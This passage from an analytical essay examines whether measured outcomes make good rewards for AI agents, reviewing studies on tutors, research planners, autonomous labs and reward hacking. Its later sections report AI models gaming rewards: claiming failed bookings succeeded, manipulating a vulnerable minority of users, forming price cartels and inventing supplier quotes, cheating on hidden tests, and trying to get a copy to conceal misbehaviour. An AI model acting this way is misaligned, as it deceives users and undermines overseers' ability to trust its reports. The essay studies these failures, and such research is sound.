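| Delayed unaided test | Months | Comparing ways to run a whole course, as in Taipei | Skills outside the syllabus |
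| Transfer test | As long as the developer waits before giving it | Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues recommend a delayed one as the true measure of learning, but did not use one | Uses of the subject that the test doesn't cover |

Testing students without the tutor's help instead of with it seems well worthwhile. It takes an hour or two, and Bastani and colleagues' results show that it can reverse the conclusion about whether a tutor works. There is less evidence for waiting longer before the test, because none of these experiments gave the same students an immediate and a delayed test and compared the rankings. Northcutt and colleagues did not measure whether their students' gains lasted, partly because AI models improve so quickly that the tutors would be out of date by the time the results arrived.

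Waiting for exam results also reduces how much an agent can learn. One pass through Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues' 10,000 problems produces 80,000 scored conversations. With real students, reliably detecting a 0.15 SD difference between two ways of teaching takes about 700 students per group, if nothing else is known about them. In a course like the one in Taipei, the agent would wait five months for the result of that one comparison.

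A developer could therefore train the Spanish tutor on short unaided quizzes and use the final exam to check the quizzes. If the versions of the tutor whose students do best on the quizzes also produce the best exam results, the quizzes are a reasonable reward. If they don't, the developer has to change the quizzes and wait a term to find out whether the change worked.

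## Would experimental results train a better science agent?

Silver and Sutton would reward an agent that designs materials based on their strength and stiffness in simulation, and an agent that works on global warming based on observed carbon dioxide levels. The reward could instead come from a scientist's judgement of whether the agent's suggested experiment looks promising. Scientists make such judgements whenever they review a grant application or help a student choose a project. Researchers have tested how well these judgements predict how the work turns out.

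### Rating ideas before and after trying them

Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, followed research ideas from proposal to result. In their earlier study, human experts and an AI agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet proposed new ways of prompting language models. Expert reviewers who didn't know where each idea came from rated the AI's ideas as significantly more novel.

For the follow-up, 43 researchers each carried out one of these ideas, 19 from people and 24 from the AI. The researchers chose a topic and received a random idea within it, so they couldn't pick the ones that looked best. They could change details such as the datasets, but not the proposed method. They spent an average of 103 hours each and wrote a short paper. Then 58 reviewers, who also didn't know the source of each idea, scored the papers and code. The table gives average scores out of 10.

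| Measure | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

On every measure, the AI's ideas scored higher than the human ideas before the experiments and lower afterwards. Their scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores did, although the final differences between the two groups could be due to chance. An agent trained on the first ratings would have learned to produce ideas like the AI's, even though there was no evidence that such ideas lead to better research.

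Reviewers of the proposals often assumed that the method would work. Reviewers who saw the results could tell when a method barely beat a simple alternative, used too much computing power or lacked an obvious comparison. Part of the drop occurred because the researchers replaced human judges with automatic scoring in six of the AI's ideas to save time and money. One of these ideas had excited reviewers because it involved native speakers of several languages, and a later reviewer criticised the paper for leaving them out. Excluding all six ideas didn't change the conclusions.

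For training, the ranking of the ideas matters more than their average scores, and the two sets of ratings barely agreed on it. The correlation between overall scores was −0.09 for the AI's ideas and 0.16 for the human ones. With so few ideas, though, a correlation would have to reach about 0.4 to be distinguishable from zero. Disagreement between reviewers also makes them look less skilled than they are. If half the variation in each set of scores were noise, a true correlation of 0.5 would appear as only 0.25. The results therefore suggest that these experts were at best moderately good at predicting success.

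The second set of scores is still human opinion, though better informed. To score effectiveness, a reviewer mostly had to check whether the method had beaten the alternatives, but excitement remains a matter of taste even after the results are in. The first ratings erred mainly by overvaluing weak ideas rather than undervaluing strong ones. The weak correlations suggest that some ideas with poor first ratings turned out fairly well, but averages can't show how many.

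### Training a research planner on rubrics

Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, trained language models to plan research without carrying out any of the plans, because running experiments is slow and expensive. Their method works as follows:

1. A language model reads a published paper and describes the goal its researchers started with. It also writes a rubric of features that a good plan needs, which a second model cuts to ten criteria.
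2. The model in training sees the goal but not the rubric, and writes a plan of up to 750 words.
3. A copy of the model from before training marks the plan against the rubric. A criterion counts as met only if the relevant part of the plan also follows seven general guidelines, such as justifying its choices and avoiding unnecessary cost.
4. The reward is the share of criteria met, minus 1 if the plan breaks the length or format rules.

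Training compares eight plans for the same goal and adjusts the model's weights based on the comparison, using the method DeepSeek used for R1-Zero. The main 30-billion-parameter model learned from 6,872 machine-learning papers. Experts then compared its plans with the starting model's plans for 100 new goals. They preferred the trained model's plan in 70% of comparisons. Its plans had an average mark of 7.9 out of 10, compared with 7.3 for the starting model's.

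In 73% of comparisons, the experts also predicted that the trained model's plan would lead to better results. Nobody tested those predictions, and the reviewers in Si and colleagues' study had struggled with much the same task. The experts did see one drawback to the training, since they judged the trained model's plan more feasible in only 36% of comparisons.

The rubrics come from finished research, so they can penalise a better approach, as medical rubrics based on guidelines can. For example, one goal is to improve the instructions that language models follow when they use software tools, and one of its ten criteria requires a trial-and-error method that imitates how people learn to use tools. A plan that took another approach could lose a tenth of its reward, however well it would have worked. The experts judged 84% of the criteria they checked to be at least necessary for a good plan,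 so most criteria probably do little harm of this kind.

The model that marked the plans was another source of error. After about 120 training steps, its scores kept rising, but those from Claude Sonnet 4, a stronger model, no longer kept pace. The later plans contained more unnecessary detail, which may have led the weaker model to score them too highly. Goel and colleagues therefore used the version from step 100. As in Gao and colleagues' experiments, the developers needed a better judge to know when to stop training.

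### A laboratory that returns measurements

An agent can learn from real experiments if a laboratory runs them quickly enough. Smith, Wong and colleagues, in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, connected OpenAI's GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory run by the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. They wanted to reduce the cost of *cell-free protein synthesis*, which makes proteins in a mixture of DNA, chemicals and the contents of broken-up cells (the *lysate*). They chose a protein that glows, so brightness shows how much the mixture has made. The loop had four steps:

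1. GPT-5 designs a plate of 78 different mixtures, with four copies of each.
2. Software checks that the robots can make them.
3. The robots prepare the mixtures, usually keep them at 30°C for 20 hours, and measure their brightness.
4. Software converts brightness into protein yield and returns the results to GPT-5, which designs the next round.

GPT-5 designed 480 plates, with 29,527 different mixtures, over six rounds in six months. The whole project tested about 36,000 mixtures on more than 580 plates. The best mixture made protein for $422 a gram, 40% less than the $698 for the best published mixture. It also yielded 27% more protein per litre.

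Smith and colleagues don't report any training of GPT-5's weights. The model received the results as data files, so only its context changed. Silver and Sutton count this as reinforcement learning, which a footnote in their essay defines to include adapting "in-context based on feedback from the environment". But a copy of GPT-5 without the files would have learned nothing from the experiments. Smith and colleagues say the laboratory now produces enough data to support reinforcement learning, which could make what the model learns permanent.

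It is hard to tell how much of the saving came from GPT-5's use of feedback, because performance jumped after the researchers made several changes at once. Before the fourth round, they gave GPT-5 internet access, data-analysis tools and the paper describing the best published mixture. They also changed the DNA and improved the lysate.

A litre of the new mixture cost about 23% less than the old one. Lysate and DNA accounted for more than 90% of the old mixture's cost, so most of the saving must have come from using less of them. Smith and colleagues used the same amounts of both in every mixture unless they noted otherwise, so this reduction was apparently another human contribution. The $698 figure also comes from the earlier paper, not from a side-by-side test.

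The project informally tested whether judging designs in advance helped. In the first three rounds, another language model, acting as a senior scientist, scored GPT-5's designs before the robots ran them. The fourth and fifth rounds used no such scores, and the sixth used a rubric written by experts. The best mixtures came from some designs that the senior scientist had scored high and others it had scored low, and costs also fell in the rounds without scoring. The advance scores had no obvious benefit, though this is weak evidence because other things changed between rounds.

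GPT-5's own predictions were more useful. Before it saw the earlier paper, it suggested adding several ingredients that ended up in the best mixtures. However, it did not suggest nicotinamide, which it later used in every top mixture.

The measurements also needed human attention. In the first round, yields from identical mixtures varied by more than 40% on some plates, and Ginkgo's staff reduced this to a typical 17% by changing the chemical stocks. Even accurately measured yields depended on the container, as the table shows.

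| Mixture | Yield in a small plate well (g/L) | Yield in a tube (g/L) | Cost per gram in a tube |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best published mixture | About 0.25 | 2.39 | $698 |
| Cheapest new mixture | 0.29 | 3.04 | $422 |
| Good in both containers | 0.72 | 3.04 | $430 |
| Highest average yield in a plate | 0.78 | 2.77 | $466 |

An agent rewarded for yield in plates would choose the last mixture, but someone who makes protein in tubes would do better with either of the two above it. The researchers think the difference is largely due to oxygen, which reaches the mixture more easily in a tube. They had to retest promising mixtures in tubes by hand. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) adds that the results cover only one protein and one production system, and may not carry over to others.

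### What did the A-Lab make?

Brightness is a fairly direct measure of how much glowing protein a mixture contains. Identifying an unfamiliar solid is harder, as the dispute over the A-Lab shows. This robotic laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California mixes powders, heats them and examines the products with X-rays. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023) announced its first results in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*. Chemistry World reports that the team claimed 41 new compounds from 58 attempts in 17 days, running 21 experiments a day.

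The A-Lab starts with recipes from models trained on published research. It X-rays each sample, and the atoms in the crystals scatter the X-rays into a pattern of peaks. Software compares this pattern with the one predicted for the target material. If the target makes up half the sample or less, an algorithm proposes a new recipe based on the chemical reactions recorded so far. The A-Lab stores those reactions in a database, so it can learn from an experiment without changing any network's weights.

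In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) examined the same X-ray data for 43 materials, including two that people had helped to make, and concluded that none were new. About two thirds were probably known compounds whose atoms were less ordered than those in the A-Lab's targets. Other samples looked more like known materials, or mixtures of them, than like the target. The A-Lab had identified a few correctly, but other chemists had already reported them.

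The targets came from computer models in which each element occupies its own set of positions in the crystal. In many real crystals, two elements share the same positions at random, as sodium and potassium do in a mixture of their salts. Researchers can't always tell these arrangements apart with X-rays, especially if the two elements have similar numbers of electrons. Leeman and colleagues therefore argue that researchers who claim a new material must show not only that the data match the target well, but also that known materials can't explain the data equally well.

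Gerbrand Ceder, one of the A-Lab's leaders, conceded that a person could analyse the samples better than its software, according to VentureBeat's *AI meets materials science*. He said the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could do. The revised paper, *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, drops "novel" from its title. It reports 36 successes out of 57 targets, with four more inconclusive. It also counts a partly disordered version of a target as a success, so the A-Lab can count a sample as a success when its critics consider it an already known material.

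The A-Lab's original software would have rewarded an agent for making new materials when it had made known ones. More robots and samples would not have corrected this, because the mistake was in how the software interpreted the X-ray data. Crystallographers found the mistake by applying their expertise to the results. They made their judgement after the experiments, so a reward based on it would still be grounded in the experimental results.

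Feedback from experiments also accounted for a fairly small part of the A-Lab's success. Of the 36 materials in the revised paper, 30 came from the initial recipes based on published research. The algorithm that learned from failed attempts found better recipes for nine targets, including six for which the initial recipes had produced nothing.

### From the simulator to the sample

A simulator can test a material without anyone making it, but the material may be impossible to make, or a real sample may behave differently. Simulations had predicted that all of the A-Lab's targets would be stable or very nearly so, but the lab failed to make 17 of them. Szymanski and colleagues blame slow reactions for 11 of these failures and errors in the calculations for three. In one case, the lab tried to make La5Mn5O16 and kept getting LaMnO3, which the simulation had predicted would be highly unstable,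 although chemists have often made it. An agent rewarded for simulated stability would have earned a high reward for La5Mn5O16, which probably isn't stable.

The calculations behind these predictions describe ordered crystals at absolute zero. Such calculations usually predict stiffness better than strength, because stiffness depends mainly on the bonds between atoms, while strength also depends on flaws. Ordinary glass breaks under a small fraction of the load its bonds could bear, because tiny surface cracks concentrate the force. An agent would learn very little about making stronger glass from a simulator that leaves out cracks.

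Searching through many designs makes these errors more serious, because the design with the highest simulated score is often one that the simulator overrates. If the real differences between designs and the simulator's errors are independent, follow bell curves and vary by the same amount, then on average half of the top design's apparent advantage is error. Developers can reduce this problem by making the most promising designs, measuring them and using the results to correct the simulator. Smith and colleagues similarly screened mixtures in plates and retested the best ones in tubes.

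### Why global carbon dioxide is a poor reward

The amount of carbon dioxide in the air can be measured without a simulator, but it would be a much worse reward than simulated stiffness. If an agent's advice prevented a million tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions in a year, it would lower the level by at most 0.00013 parts per million, because raising the level by one part per million takes about 7.8 billion tonnes of the gas.

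Forests and oceans absorb more carbon dioxide in some years than in others. If this variation typically changes the yearly rise in atmospheric carbon dioxide by half a part per million, it is about 3,900 times the size of the agent's effect. To detect that effect reliably, researchers would need data from about 240 million years with the agent's advice and another 240 million without it.

*Delay* makes matters worse. If the agent suggests a new way to make cement, companies may need years to build the factories. The carbon dioxide level the agent measures today also reflects decades of emissions, most of them from before it gave any advice.

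Even with no noise or delay, the reward wouldn't show which of the agent's actions had helped. If the agent gave 10,000 pieces of advice in a year, they would all receive the same reward, which would also depend on what everyone else on Earth did. If forests grew well that year, training would reinforce both good and bad advice. Random assignment helps solve this problem in medicine, but there is only one atmosphere, so researchers can't set up a control group.

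Silver and Sutton accept that a useful step towards a long-term goal may bring no immediate benefit, and they suggest that an agent could learn a *world model*, which predicts the consequences of its actions. For example, a climate agent might learn from gas meters how much fuel insulation saves, then estimate the effect of insulating a whole city. This seems much more practical than learning directly from the global carbon dioxide level. But the agent would then be learning from gas meters and its own predictions, and the global level would be at most a distant check on them.

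Materials research offers much faster and clearer feedback. A testing machine can stretch a metal bar to breaking point in minutes, and the result depends on that bar, not on what other laboratories did that day. If the result looks odd, the laboratory can make and test ten more bars. A climate agent could get somewhat similar feedback by working with individual factories. It could suggest changes at a randomly chosen half of them and compare the two halves' fuel use per tonne of cement over the following months.

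## What goes wrong when a measured outcome becomes the reward?

An agent rewarded for cutting the fuel that a cement factory burns per tonne could recommend running the kiln too cool, which would save fuel but make weaker cement. The developers could add a strength test to the reward, but a common test is done 28 days after mixing, so the agent might then favour a recipe that passes at 28 days and crumbles after ten years. Although no rater scored the agent's advice, somebody decided that fuel use, and then strength at 28 days, was a good enough stand-in for what builders need. The agent learns from the flaws in that decision just as it would learn from a rater's mistakes.

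Silver and Sutton expect many measurable outcomes to be available, and list more than twenty possible rewards, including profit, sales, likes, success and error rates. Researchers have tried several of these signals, or similar ones, on language models.

### When is a proxy safe to maximise?

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave what they describe as the first formal definition of the problem. Let U(π) be the average true value of what a policy π does, and M(π) the average measurement it earns. The proxy is *hackable* if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

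M(π′) > M(π) and U(π′) < U(π)

Switching from π to π′ then raises the measurement but lowers the true value. If no such pair exists, the proxy is *unhackable*, and raising the measurement can never lower the true value.

Their example is a household robot that cleans some or all of three rooms. The table compares what each room is worth to the owner with the points the robot earns for cleaning it, in the order attic, bedroom, kitchen.

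| True value | Points | Hackable? |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | No |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Yes: the attic alone earns more than the other two rooms together |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | No |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Yes: the attic and bedroom earn more than the kitchen alone |

A designer can therefore sometimes leave things out safely if they matter little enough. But these answers assume that the robot follows a fixed plan. A language model's policy is a set of probabilities, and if the robot can also act at random, the first row fails too. A robot that always cleans only the attic earns 1 point and is worth 1 to its owner. A robot that always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic nine times in ten earns less, at 0.9 points, but is worth more, at 1.9.

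Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in general. If the agent can choose any mix of probabilities, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies in the same order as the true value does, or if one of the two gives every policy the same score. This is because a policy's average score is a weighted sum of how often it does each thing. If every policy is a point on a map, with true value rising towards the north and the proxy rising towards the north-east, a step slightly south of east raises the proxy and lowers the true value. Such a step exists whenever the two directions differ, however slightly. Considering only policies that already score close to the maximum doesn't help, because there is still room among them to take that step.

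The theorem also applies to raters. The doctor's opinion of sleep plans is hackable, because switching from a later bedtime to a darker bedroom raises the score she gives but leaves the man worse off. Silver and Sutton's ceiling and reward hacking are therefore the same mathematical relation between a reward and what it is meant to measure. People call it a ceiling when they are thinking of the good policy that training abandoned, and hacking when they are thinking of the bad one it adopted.

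A hackable proxy won't necessarily lead to hacking. A proxy counts as hackable if it misranks a single pair of policies, even if training would never reach them, and Skalse and colleagues concede that this definition may be too strict. Whether hacking occurs depends greatly on how far training pushes the policy. Suppose an agent writes a shop's product pages and its reward is sales. It can make five honest improvements, such as clearer photographs, each of which adds 3 sales and 3 units of true value. It can also add twenty exaggerations, each of which adds 1 sale but harms buyers, lowering true value by 1 unit. If training finds the largest gains first, sales and true value both rise by 15, and a developer who stopped there would conclude that sales were an excellent reward. If training continues until the agent has added all the exaggerations, sales end up 35 higher than at the start and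 true value 5 lower.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a less strict definition from earlier work. It covers only proxies that correlate with the true value under a reference policy, such as the starting model. A proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it achieves less true value than the reference policy. If only ten exaggerations were available, true value would end 5 above the start, so sales would not count as hackable, even though buyers had been better off halfway through.

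### Sales, votes and likes

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over simulated audiences. The models wrote sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign statements from real candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. GPT-4o-mini played 20 audience members with different personalities, who compared two versions of each message. Training made the models more likely to produce the version the majority chose. In the method shown below, the model also learned to predict what the audience members thought of each version. The models had instructions to stay truthful.

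El and Zou then had each trained model compete against its original version before the same kind of audience, and used GPT-4o to look for false or misleading claims. A gain of 5 points means the trained model won 55% of the contests.

| Signal | Model | Gain (points above 50%) | Deceptive messages, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 0.5 | 0.9% → 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 5.9 | 2.3% → 2.6% |
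| Votes | Qwen | 3.0 | 5.7% → 7.2% |
| Votes | Llama | 4.9 | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Likes | Qwen | 7.5 | 1.7% → 4.8% |
| Likes | Llama | 2.4 | 7.8% → 5.5% |

Deception increased in five of the six cases and fell in Llama's social media posts. One of the trained models described a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't mention the material. Another changed the reported death toll of a bombing from "at least 78" to 80. The paper's abstract gives figures that sound larger, such as a 188.6% increase in disinformation on social media, which is a rise from 1.7% to 4.8% of posts. The abstract also pairs some gains with harms from a different model or training method.

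Most of the extra sales probably didn't come from outright lies. After training, Llama's pitches won about 59 more contests per thousand than an even split, but GPT-4o flagged false claims in only 26 pitches per thousand. Even if every flagged pitch won only because of its false claim, those wins would explain less than half the gain. The rest may have come from better writing, or from vague boasts such as "high-quality materials", which GPT-4o may not have flagged.

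The audiences were simulated, but El and Zou also tested Llama's sales pitches on people. They preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 comparisons (56%), which is close to the simulated result. El and Zou did not run the same check for votes or likes.

A sale depends on the buyer's prejudgement, even though it looks like a grounded reward because it happens after the pitch. The buyer chooses the watch case from the agent's description, before she has held it. The same is true of a vote for a candidate, or a like from somebody who hasn't read the news article. Each measures a real consequence for the seller, the candidate or the person posting, but reflects only the audience's prediction of what they will get. Rewarding the agent for sales minus returns would be closer to what Silver and Sutton say they want, although it would still depend on the buyer noticing that the case isn't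 silicone.

### Users who can be manipulated

In Silver and Sutton's scheme, users' reports of their satisfaction adjust which measurements the agent pursues. This adjustment is supposed to correct flaws elsewhere in the scheme, so flawed reports would affect the correction itself.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the model tried to book a ticket and the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to react badly to news of an error, so the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. In another, users told a chatbot acting as a therapist about temptations such as drug use, and rewarded it for encouraging them to give in. The model had been safety-trained and gave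 sensible advice at first, but within a few rounds of training it was encouraging users to give in.

Most real users wouldn't reward a therapist for encouraging harmful behaviour, so the researchers ran the second setting again with only 2% of users who would. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users and gave everyone else appropriate advice. It distinguished the two groups by what their background information implied about their character, and it still targeted the 2% when that information didn't describe them as gullible.

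A small minority can have this effect because a policy's answer depends on the situation, which includes the user. If the model can tell the 2% from the 98%, its answers to one group can change without affecting its answers to the other, so the larger group doesn't prevent the effect. A health assistant that had followed someone's sleep, diet and moods for months, as Silver and Sutton imagine, would have far more information for telling users apart than the model in this experiment.

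Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually has no information about the individual paid annotator who will score its answer, so it can exploit only weaknesses that annotators share. User feedback may be easier to manipulate, even if it is better grounded than an annotator's score.

The simulated users are a serious limitation, because the researchers wrote the prompts that made some of them reward harmful answers, and nobody knows what share of real users would do the same. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how training on such feedback changes a model than of how common it is. Similar behaviour also appeared in another family of models, with up to 27 billion parameters.

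### Profit from a vending machine

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, has studied how models behave when asked to make money. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the company's main test, in which a model runs a simulated vending machine business for a year. The model orders stock, sets prices and negotiates with suppliers, some of whom are dishonest. Its instructions are to do whatever it takes to maximise its bank balance. In a competitive version, the Arena, several models run machines at the same location.

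This evaluation doesn't update the model's weights based on its profits. It shows what models do when asked to make a profit, which is weaker evidence than an experiment that used profit as the training reward.

Several of Anthropic's Claude models have cheated in pursuit of a measured outcome. In February 2026, Futurism reported that Claude Opus 4.6 formed a price cartel, steered competitors towards expensive suppliers and later denied doing so. In June, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reported that Claude Fable 5 invented a lower quote from a rival distributor to get a better deal. Fable 5 was also the only one of three models in the Vending-Bench Arena to propose price-fixing.

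Claude Opus 5 then set a record, with an average final balance of $11,182. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*, it made up supplier bids, broke agreements with rivals and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Opus 5 broke 11 agreements, compared with two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and one by Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

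The most profitable model broke the most agreements, but with only three models this could be a coincidence. Some of the broken promises may have helped customers. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it, which was bad faith towards its rivals but let customers buy drinks for less. The ignored refunds are a clearer case of profit at the customers' expense. Using the final balance as a reward would reinforce all of this behaviour, along with the good stock management that also raised the balance.

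### Passing the test without doing the task

A software test seems harder to manipulate than a customer because flattery doesn't work on it. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had trouble with tests in June when it tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's *time horizon*. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

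METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested on the same setup. It counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. The estimate depends almost entirely on how METR treats such runs.

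| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (the usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those runs out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Outside the range METR trusts |

METR considers none of these estimates robust. Based on other evidence, it believes the model's software and research abilities are not far beyond its competitors'. Automatic scoring with no human check would have produced the last estimate, which is about 24 times the first. These runs were also an evaluation, but training uses the same kind of test as a reward, and a reward that counted the cheating as success would have reinforced it.

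To get the first figure, somebody had to decide which successes were legitimate. They made that judgement after the agent had acted and could inspect its work, so it isn't the kind of human judgement that Silver and Sutton object to. But even in software, where outcomes are quick and easy to measure, a person had to check the measurement.

Skalse and colleagues use the term *reward tampering* for cases where an agent interferes with the process that produces its reward, for example by altering a sensor or the memory that stores the score. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Greenblatt (2026) reports on behalf of METR and Redwood Research that the OpenAI agents involved in the July attack on the AI company Hugging Face had been trying to trick a test's scorer into accepting cheats.

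Hacks learned on one task can also spread to others. Williams and colleagues found that harmful behaviour consistently carried over between versions of the same setting, such as from one kind of temptation to another, and often to quite different settings. So a developer who finds a cheat on one test has some reason to look for others elsewhere.

### Can developers patch the hacks?

Defenders of measured rewards can reply that developers find and fix many of these hacks. A programmer can hide the tests properly, and a shop can subtract returns from sales. Skalse and colleagues wrote in 2022 that developers who took some care had usually been able to avoid reward hacking in practice. They recommend using an imperfect reward to train a policy in a controlled setting, then checking the policy before anyone relies on it.

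The vending tests offer some support. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* found that Opus 4.8, released in May, had dropped most of its predecessors' deceptive tactics and fixed prices less often. It also performed worse, though its better conduct may not be the cause, because at its highest effort setting it had to compress its memory more than twice as often. Fable 5, released in June, went back to tactics that Opus 4.8 had largely abandoned.

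Patches can also change the hack instead of removing it. Williams and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations before training. In the booking task, this stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. These replies earned good ratings, passed the filter, and would be much harder for a user to recognise as deception. In the therapy task, mixing in standard safety data did little to reduce the harmful advice, even when it made up three quarters of the training data.

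Agents game human approval too, as Liang and colleagues' shop assistant and the flattering GPT-4o update showed. These hacks are, if anything, harder to fix than an exploitable software test, because a programmer can rewrite a test in an afternoon but can't change what people like to hear.

Measurements vary just as much in how easily a developer can fix them. A cheat in a software test may be obvious from the code, but only a randomised trial, CAST, revealed the harm done by the heart-rhythm drugs it tested.

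### What would each failure look like?

When a rater's judgement limits what an agent can learn, there is almost no evidence of the limit. The rater's scores keep rising, and patients don't complain about better advice they never received. Scores also rise when an agent games a measurement, but the agent has to act to raise them, and people can examine what it did.

| Failure | What could reveal it | Why developers might miss it |
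|---|---|---|
| A rater undervalues a good strategy | Trying the strategy anyway and measuring the result | They have no particular reason to try it |
| A rater approves a bad answer | A later outcome, or a rater with more time or information | The answer looks good to the people checking it |
| An agent games a measurement | Reading what the agent did, or taking a different measurement | The cheating is rare, subtle or aimed at a few people |

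The limit set by a doctor's judgement does less immediate damage, since patients keep getting advice she approves of. But it could go unnoticed for years, because finding it requires deliberately giving some patients advice she thinks is worse.

Looking for gamed measurements is more straightforward, but it takes a lot of reading. Suppose an assistant manipulates 2% of its users and treats the rest well. A reviewer who reads conversations with 30 randomly chosen users has a 55% chance of seeing no manipulated users. She would have to read about 150 conversations to have a 95% chance of including at least one, and she would still have to recognise the manipulation. Automatic tests may not help. The models that Williams and colleagues trained with 2% of users open to manipulation scored no worse than the original model on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity. Extra safety training improved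 models' scores on these tests but did not make their advice in the therapy task much safer.

A second measurement can serve as a check as long as it isn't part of the reward. If the shop trains its agent on sales and audits it by counting returns, a rise in returns is a warning. If the shop adds returns to the reward, the agent can lower them by making the returns form hard to find, and the shop needs a third measurement. The same applies to monitoring. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating was so overt, because it suggests that OpenAI would also catch more dangerous tendencies. METR partly credits OpenAI's decision not to train against the model's written reasoning, since such training could teach a model to conceal its intentions.

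METR would be more worried if future models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection. OpenAI had already reported incidents in which GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR says evaluators would need deep access to the developer's internal systems to tell whether a model has stopped cheating or has learned to hide it, which a traditional pre-release test doesn't give them.

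## Can people steer an agent that is rewarded by its environment?

Silver and Sutton don't expect anyone to choose the right measurement on the first try, so in their scheme people would steer the agent by adjusting its goal as it learns, without rating its individual actions. Some safety researchers doubt that this would work with a very capable agent, and others want to keep human foresight in the reward.

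### How complaints change the reward

The scheme has four steps:

1. The user states a goal, such as improving her fitness.
2. A neural network reads the agent's interactions with the user and the environment, picks out relevant measurements, and combines them into one number. For fitness, these might be heart rate, sleep duration and steps.
3. The agent learns to make that number as large as possible.
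4. The user reports how satisfied she is, and training adjusts the network accordingly.

The simplest such network computes a weighted sum. If m₁, m₂ and m₃ are the measurements and w₁, w₂ and w₃ their weights, the reward is

R_w = w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + w₃m₃

The agent finds the policy π_w that earns the highest average R_w. The network's task is to find the weights for which the user is most satisfied with the resulting policy:

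inner level: π_w = the policy that maximises E[R_w]

outer level: choose w to maximise the user's satisfaction with π_w

Silver and Sutton call this a bi-level optimisation, meaning one optimisation problem inside another. They hope a little human data at the outer level can direct a large amount of learning at the inner level.

Suppose the agent can recommend two exercise plans, and all three weights start at 1. The user complains that the hard runs are exhausting, and each complaint raises the weight on sleep by 1.

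| Plan | Extra steps (thousands a day) | Extra sleep (hours) | Fall in resting heart rate | Reward at first | After one complaint | After two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard run every day | 6 | −1 | 5 | 10 | 9 | 8 |
| Brisk walks with rest days | 4 | 0.5 | 3 | 7.5 | 8 | 8.5 |

After the second complaint, the agent switches to walks. The user didn't need to know that walks would work. An expert's low opinion also wouldn't have ruled out a stranger routine that scored even better.

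But the complaint helps only if the network changes the right weight. If the network had cut the weight on steps to zero instead, the hard run would still have scored higher, 4 to 3.5. *Experience Is More Than Reward*, a blog post from August 2026, criticizes the essay for not explaining how the network would decide which signal should dominate when two conflict.

### Can a language model write the reward?

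A language model seems a natural choice for turning a goal into a reward, since it can read the goal in plain words. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) tested how closely Gemini 3 could match "true" reward functions written for earlier research. The three simulated tasks were setting pandemic lockdown rules, giving insulin to a patient with diabetes, and controlling self-driving cars on a highway. Each task had two true reward functions.

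In the direct method, Gemini read a description of the goal and wrote a reward function. The researchers compared this with their own method, EARS, which has two stages. First, one language model plays a stakeholder and another a facilitator, and they agree on a short list of measurable features. Then a program generates pairs of outcomes, such as few critical cases under a long, strict lockdown and more cases under lighter rules. A language model given the description picks the better outcome in each pair, and the program fits the features' weights to these choices.

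The table gives results for the insulin task. A score of 1 means the written reward and the true reward rank 500 simulated runs in the same order, 0 means the two rankings are unrelated, and −1 means they are opposite.

| True goal | Description given | Reward written directly | EARS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimise health risks | Realistic | 0.27 | 0.85 |
| Minimise health risks | Very detailed, based on the true reward's code | 0.21 | 0.84 |
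| Reduce the cost of treatment and the risk of death | Realistic | 0.79 | 0.89 |
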